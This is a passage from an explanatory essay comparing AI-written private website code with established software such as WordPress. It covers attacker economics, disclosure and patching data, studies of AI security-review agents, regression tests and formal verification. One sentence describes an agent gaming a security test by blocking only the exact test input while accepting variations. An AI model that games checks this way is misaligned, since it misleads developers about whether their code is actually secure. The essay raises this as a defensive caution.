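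Even if finding a flaw costs almost nothing, a criminal still has to sort through the stolen data and persuade the victim to pay. Doing this by hand might cost more than a small organisation, such as a charity, would ever pay. If a model does it, small organisations become more profitable targets.

Schneier and his co-authors also suggest that attackers could look for new vulnerabilities during a break-in, instead of months beforehand. This would be especially a problem for a company's private tools. An attacker who enters the network with a stolen password could have an agent examine whatever it finds there, and the tools' source code may be on the same network. An obscure tool that was safe from outside attackers might then be the easiest way to reach more data.

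In Verizon's data for 2025, the median attacker who used AI used it for 15 documented techniques, and some used it for 40 or 50. But most of the malware that attackers wrote with AI did familiar things. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. Attackers seem to have used AI mainly for things they already knew how to do, which would not lead them to target uncommon software.

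These figures describe malware, not the search for new flaws, so they are only indirect evidence. They also stop in late 2025, before Mythos Preview. Verizon says it has seen early signs in 2026 of growing AI use in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says AI is cutting the time attacks take from months to hours.

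### Whether a small site is worth the attempt

Cheaper attacks don't make every victim worthwhile. For one victim, and an attempt that may fail, the earlier formula for the value of an attack becomes:

expected profit = chance of success × value of the victim − cost of the attempt

The charity's site was worth £200 to an attacker in the earlier example. The other figures below are invented too.

| Attacker | Chance of success | Cost of the attempt | Expected profit |
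|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist working by hand | 100% | £10,000 | −£9,800 |
| AI agent without the code | 1% | £5 | −£3 |
| AI agent with leaked code | 10% | £5 | £15 |
| Cheaper AI agent without the code | 1% | £1 | £1 |

The second row is the best reply to Bugaev. The agent's attempt costs 2,000 times less than the specialist's, but the attacker still loses money because the agent usually fails without access to the code. Keeping the code secret helps the charity in this case, as long as it stays secret.

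In the last row, the expected profit is only £1 per site, but an attacker who tries 100,000 similar sites could expect to make £100,000. The attacker needs to find a new flaw in each site because the code differs, but this no longer matters if finding one is cheap enough. Owners of small private sites could therefore lose their protection at about the same time, once the cost of an attempt drops below £2.

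Better ways to collect money would have the same effect. If automated extortion raised the value of the average small victim from £200 to £600, the limit would rise from £2 to £6, and the agent in the second row would make a profit of £1 per site.

Attackers may still prefer richer victims. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims paid nothing, but the median payment among those who paid was $139,875. A criminal with a limited budget for AI would probably spend it on organisations like those before trying a charity worth £200. This protects the charity only while the budget is limited, because a criminal who profits from every attempt can use the money to run more agents and eventually reach the smaller sites.

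The charity can't observe any of these numbers, but it can make a successful attack worth less by storing only the donor details it needs and deleting old records. That lowers an attacker's expected profit whether the site runs on WordPress or on private code, even if the attacker already has the code.

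## Whether review and patching favour new code or established software

A flaw does little harm if someone honest finds it and the owner installs a fix before an attacker exploits it. Other people do most of this work for popular software, while the owner of a private program has to arrange all of it but can install a fix much faster.

### How the July WordPress flaws were fixed

Researchers usually report flaws in popular software through coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately and give them time to write a fix before publishing the details.

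Adam Kues of the security company Assetnote found the more serious of the two July flaws and reported it through WordPress's HackerOne programme, according to Nebula Design. Other researchers separately reported the SQL injection. WordPress's security team wrote the fixes and gave Cloudflare and other infrastructure companies advance notice.

Molteni and colleagues report that Cloudflare's blocking rules went live at 17:03 UTC on 17 July. Wordfence recorded the first probing more than six hours later. Attacks began about 90 minutes after the patch's release, so the rules were probably working before the patch was public. They covered every site whose traffic passes through Cloudflare's filter, including sites on free plans.

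Other site owners had less help. Wordfence protected its paying customers the same day but scheduled that protection for its free users for 16 August, 30 days later, so free users depended on the patch itself. WordPress also fixed its older 6.8 and 6.9 versions, so sites running them didn't have to move to a new major version. Assetnote held back the full technical details and published a tool for owners to check their sites. By 20 July the attacks had led to a government alert, NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137 affecting WordPress* (2026).

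The charity's volunteer had no part in any of this. They only needed to confirm that the automatic update had worked.

### What AI bug-finding programmes have found

Much of the searching is now done by AI. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, the company behind Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) searches open-source projects with its own models, including Mythos Preview, and publishes the totals. These are from 2 November:

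| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers have released 629 patches, covering about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. On 22 May the share was 6%, with 97 patches for 1,596 reports, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some reports are too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Some of the patched flaws may also remain on people's computers, because a patch counts once maintainers release it, even if users haven't installed it.

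Human checking is the slowest step before reporting. Outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because nobody has had time. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. That figure is probably too low, since VulnCheck also traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's work, and maintainers usually publish a CVE record along with a fix. But 442 is only about 0.5% of the CVE numbers published this year.

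Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, by VulnCheck's count. One is a critical SQL injection in Ghost, a publishing system that a charity might choose instead of WordPress. Ghost's users got the discovery and the fix for free, but they still had to install the fix.

Anthropic will also give maintainers less time from January 2027, when its usual deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The company explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. VulnCheck's figures support this, since duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, although a change in record-keeping could partly explain such a sudden jump.

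The shorter deadline could hurt users of small open-source projects. If the maintainers miss it, the flaw may become public without a patch. Anthropic says it will agree on longer timelines for flaws that are hard to fix, and it tries to include a patch or workaround with each report.

### How quickly attacks and patches arrive

Once a flaw is public, owners need to patch it before attackers exploit it. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses attacks recorded on working servers in 190 countries. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, calculates a median of 272 days from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

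| Source | Exploited flaws covered | Share exploited within a week of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7's data | 43 serious flaws, July to September 2026 | 71% |
| CrowdSec | 332 flaws, October 2024 to June 2026 | 63% |
| Heaton | 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue | 23% |

Heaton's figures are so different mainly because CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack, and because its catalogue included many old flaws when it started in 2021. The other two sources are better guides to how soon attacks on a new flaw begin, but Heaton's figures are a reminder that old flaws remain dangerous to anyone who hasn't patched them. All three sources cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

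Organisations take much longer to install patches. The credit-rating company Moody's found that they took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Moody's used data from February 2026 covering the previous two years. Verizon's median for flaws in CISA's catalogue was 43 days. The companies used different data, but their medians are several weeks longer than most attackers need to exploit a flaw.

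In CrowdSec's data, an owner who patches within a day does so before the first attack for about 64% of exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 15% for an owner who takes 87 days. The first attack may hit someone else's site, but the difference is still large. Established software therefore deserves its good reputation mostly when it updates itself, as WordPress did in July. A company that runs a popular product but installs patches by hand every three months benefits much less from other people's fixes.

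### The owner's duty

No one outside the charity will do any of this for its private site.

| | Flaw in WordPress | Flaw in the charity's private site |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks for it | Outside researchers and attackers | The volunteer, if they remember to, and attackers |
| Who hears of it first | WordPress's security team | The volunteer, if an honest finder can work out whom to tell |
| Who writes the fix | WordPress's developers | An agent, when the volunteer asks |
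| Who warns the owner | WordPress, security companies and governments | Nobody |
| Who installs the fix | WordPress, automatically | The volunteer |

John Locke, whose company Freelock maintains websites, argues that people who build their own software overlook that they must keep it secure for as long as they use it. New kinds of attack keep changing what counts as secure, so "the job is never done". With WordPress or Drupal, another popular publishing system, hundreds or thousands of other people share the work.

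Locke sells maintenance for those two systems, so this argument is also a sales pitch. But Locke isn't against AI coding and uses agents to write tests first and then code that passes them. The argument is about the upkeep after the code is written. If the charity keeps its site for five years and the volunteer spends three hours a month on security (an invented figure), the security work will take 180 hours, even though an agent wrote the program in an afternoon.

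If the volunteer leaves, WordPress will keep updating itself, but the private site won't. Established software makes the owner's duty much smaller, though, as Locke acknowledges, somebody still has to check that updates install and haven't broken anything.

### Letting AI do the maintenance

Supporters of from-scratch code can reply that AI reduces the duty too. An agent can review the whole site, write a fix and put it online within the hour. The charity doesn't have to wait for a maintainer or worry about breaking thousands of plugins. Attackers also can't study a private fix to learn what it repaired, as they did with the WordPress patch.

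Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that owners can already use to scan a repository of their choice. For each finding, the tool estimates how likely the flaw is to be real, explains how to reproduce it and gives instructions for a patch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that several companies, including Cloudflare and Mozilla, have found hundreds of vulnerabilities in their own code with Mythos Preview.

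Cloudflare now sells a similar service to selected customers. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that an OpenAI model examines the customer's code, while Cloudflare's traffic records show which pages are in use and under attack. The service proposes a patch and sometimes a firewall rule to block attacks until the patch is ready. A private program can therefore get the kind of temporary protection that WordPress sites had in July. However, Cloudflare's staff check the results before the customer sees them, and the charity would have no such staff.

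Fast repair also helps only once someone has found the flaw. The charity could fix a flaw within an hour of learning about it and still have been exposed for three years. The reply therefore depends on how many flaws an AI reviewer finds.

### A test on Airbnb's own flaws

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on past vulnerabilities in Airbnb's code. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's engineers had found these flaws, and the company had fixed them.

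The agents examined 40 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that had each introduced a flaw, and searched 49 copies of the code, each saved just before Airbnb fixed a flaw. The agents didn't know what the flaw was or whether there was one. Another model then judged whether acting on the agents' findings would have largely fixed the known flaw.

| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching existing code |
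|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

These samples are small, so the true rate for GPT-5.5 on changes could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 67%. GPT-5.5 was also the judge and might have favoured its own findings. All three models are now several versions old, and current ones may well do better.

The misses had more than one cause. Opus 4.7 dismissed 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. Most of the 12 were small, such as one altered line or a new setting. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 described odd code as an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 found that a stranger could use the same code to perform a privileged action for any user.

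The instructions probably mattered as well. Agents reviewing changes were told not to report problems they were unsure about, while agents searching existing code had to map the whole program and check every entry point. Agents opened about twice as many files in the full searches as in the reviews. The volunteer should therefore ask for an occasional full search of the site as well as a check of each change.

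All three models consistently missed mistakes in a program's business rules, known vulnerabilities in its dependencies, and unsafe input that passed through many parts of the program before doing harm. They also consistently missed the exposure of data that only an insider would know to be private, which is where LSCBench's agents did worst too. An ordinary dependency scanner can find the known vulnerabilities, and the volunteer can tell the agent which donor details are private.

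An earlier study, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, reported higher rates on 56 vulnerabilities in code that developers had obtained from ChatGPT. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found 44 to 46 of them and repaired 42 to 44, whereas models a year earlier had managed about half. But the researchers had first found those flaws with ordinary scanners, so they were probably easier than Airbnb's. The results suggest that models can usually fix the flaws they find.

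### False alarms

The Airbnb study gives no false-alarm rate because its records contain only confirmed flaws. An extra finding might be a mistake or a real flaw that nobody had reported. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in existing code, it reported an average of five other problems. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think many of these were real, but the volunteer would have to check all five.

Other evidence on false alarms varies widely. The outside firms in Anthropic's programme rejected only about 6% of the findings they checked, but they count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers don't think it's worth fixing.

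Anthropic also runs OSS Scanner, which sends findings to open-source projects without human review. When VulnCheck looked, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports about it. They decided that 19 (76%) were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. However, curl is a single project that people have already searched thoroughly. A new private site has more easy flaws to find, so a larger share of the reports about it should be real.

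False alarms are a bigger problem for a private owner than for curl, whose maintainers can recognise them. The volunteer may not be able to recognise them, and could let the agent "fix" code that was already safe. Asking the agent to demonstrate each flaw on a test copy of the site would remove many false alarms without requiring the volunteer to read code.

### Whether a second model helps

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest combining models with different strengths but didn't test it. In their results for existing code, GPT-5.5 missed 39% of the flaws and Sonnet 4.6 missed 29%. If the two models' misses were independent, both would miss about 11% of the flaws (0.39 × 0.29), so together they would find roughly 89%. If GPT-5.5 found nothing that Sonnet missed, the pair would find only 71%.

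A second model would probably catch some of the flaws that the first one misses. In three cases, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a well-known dangerous function and reported nothing, while Sonnet reliably caught that pattern. But both would still miss the kinds of flaw that all the models missed, and the second model would add false alarms of its own.

With the invented figures for the charity, each of the private site's 20 flaws adds £500 a year to the expected loss, while patched WordPress has an expected loss of £2,000 a year. Review and repair would have to remove 16 of the 20 flaws, or 80%, for the private site to match WordPress.

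| Reviewers | Share of flaws removed | Expected loss of the private site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | £10,000 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | £2,900 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, if their misses are independent | 89% | £1,100 |

Good review could therefore reverse the earlier result. The table optimistically assumes that every repair works and adds no new flaw. But it may overstate the risk from flaws that survive a review, because attackers are less likely to find them if they use similar models.

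WordPress benefits from AI review too. If researchers used it to halve the number of undiscovered flaws in WordPress, its expected loss would drop to £1,000, and the charity would have to remove 90% of the flaws in its own code to match that. The researchers would do that work whether or not the charity paid for it.

### Turning old vulnerabilities into tests

Nyffenegger advises writing a test for each published vulnerability in the original product. These tests would give a rewrite some of the benefit of the original's history. They would also repeat the same checks every time someone changes the program, whereas the results of a model's review vary from day to day.

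The developer first has to check each test against the original program's vulnerable and repaired versions. LSCBench did this for all 150 of its vulnerabilities, so the check is practical on a fairly large scale. The Airbnb study used a similar comparison to choose its 49 cases, but had a model judge whether the flaw was present.

The developer then has to adapt the test to the rewrite, which is easy for a close copy such as vinext but harder for the charity's site. A test for an old flaw in WordPress's search would have to be rewritten for the charity's own search box, and some old flaws would have no equivalent.

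Public records also leave out some repairs. As of May, nine of the 97 flaws that maintainers had patched after Anthropic's reports, or about 9%, had neither a CVE number nor a GitHub advisory. In the earlier invented example, the charity's site reproduced nine or ten of WordPress's old flaws, and tests based on public records might catch all but one of them.

That would be a big improvement, but only for old flaws. The tests wouldn't cover new mistakes in the rewrite, like the leak between simultaneous users in vinext. Patir and colleagues also warn that an agent that repairs its code until it passes a check can satisfy the check without following the principle behind it. For example, it might block the exact input in the test but accept a slight variation. The developer can guard against this by hiding some of the tests from the agent.

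### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification covers every possible input, whereas a test covers one at a time. The developer writes a specification, which states exactly what the code must do, and a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A computer then checks every step of the proof. For the charity, the specification might state that a request from one donor never returns another donor's receipt, and the proof would cover every possible pair of donors.

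Writing such proofs used to take experts so long that few projects attempted it. AI can now do much of the work. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof language Lean, used Claude to write a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Lean checked a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original.

That guarantee is useful, but it covers only files that the program itself compressed. An attacker would send a file that no compressor had produced. The researcher Kiran Gopinathan later had an AI agent attack the program. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that the proof assumes is correct. It also found a way to crash the program through the unverified code that reads archive files.

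A proof also covers only what its specification states. Someone writing a specification for vinext from Next.js's documentation and tests would probably have left out its unwritten caching rule. Claude could then have proved that the code met the specification, but the site would still have shown one user's data to another.

Formal verification is still one of the better arguments for new code. An agent can write a small program in a language designed for proofs and keep it simple enough to verify. Verifying WordPress would require specifying more than twenty years of PHP, along with plugins that can change almost any of it.

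The charity wouldn't need to verify its whole site. The agent could write a small piece of code that controls who may see which donor's records, and prove that it follows the charity's rules. Someone would still have to read the exact statement of those rules and check that every page checks permissions through this code before it shows anything.
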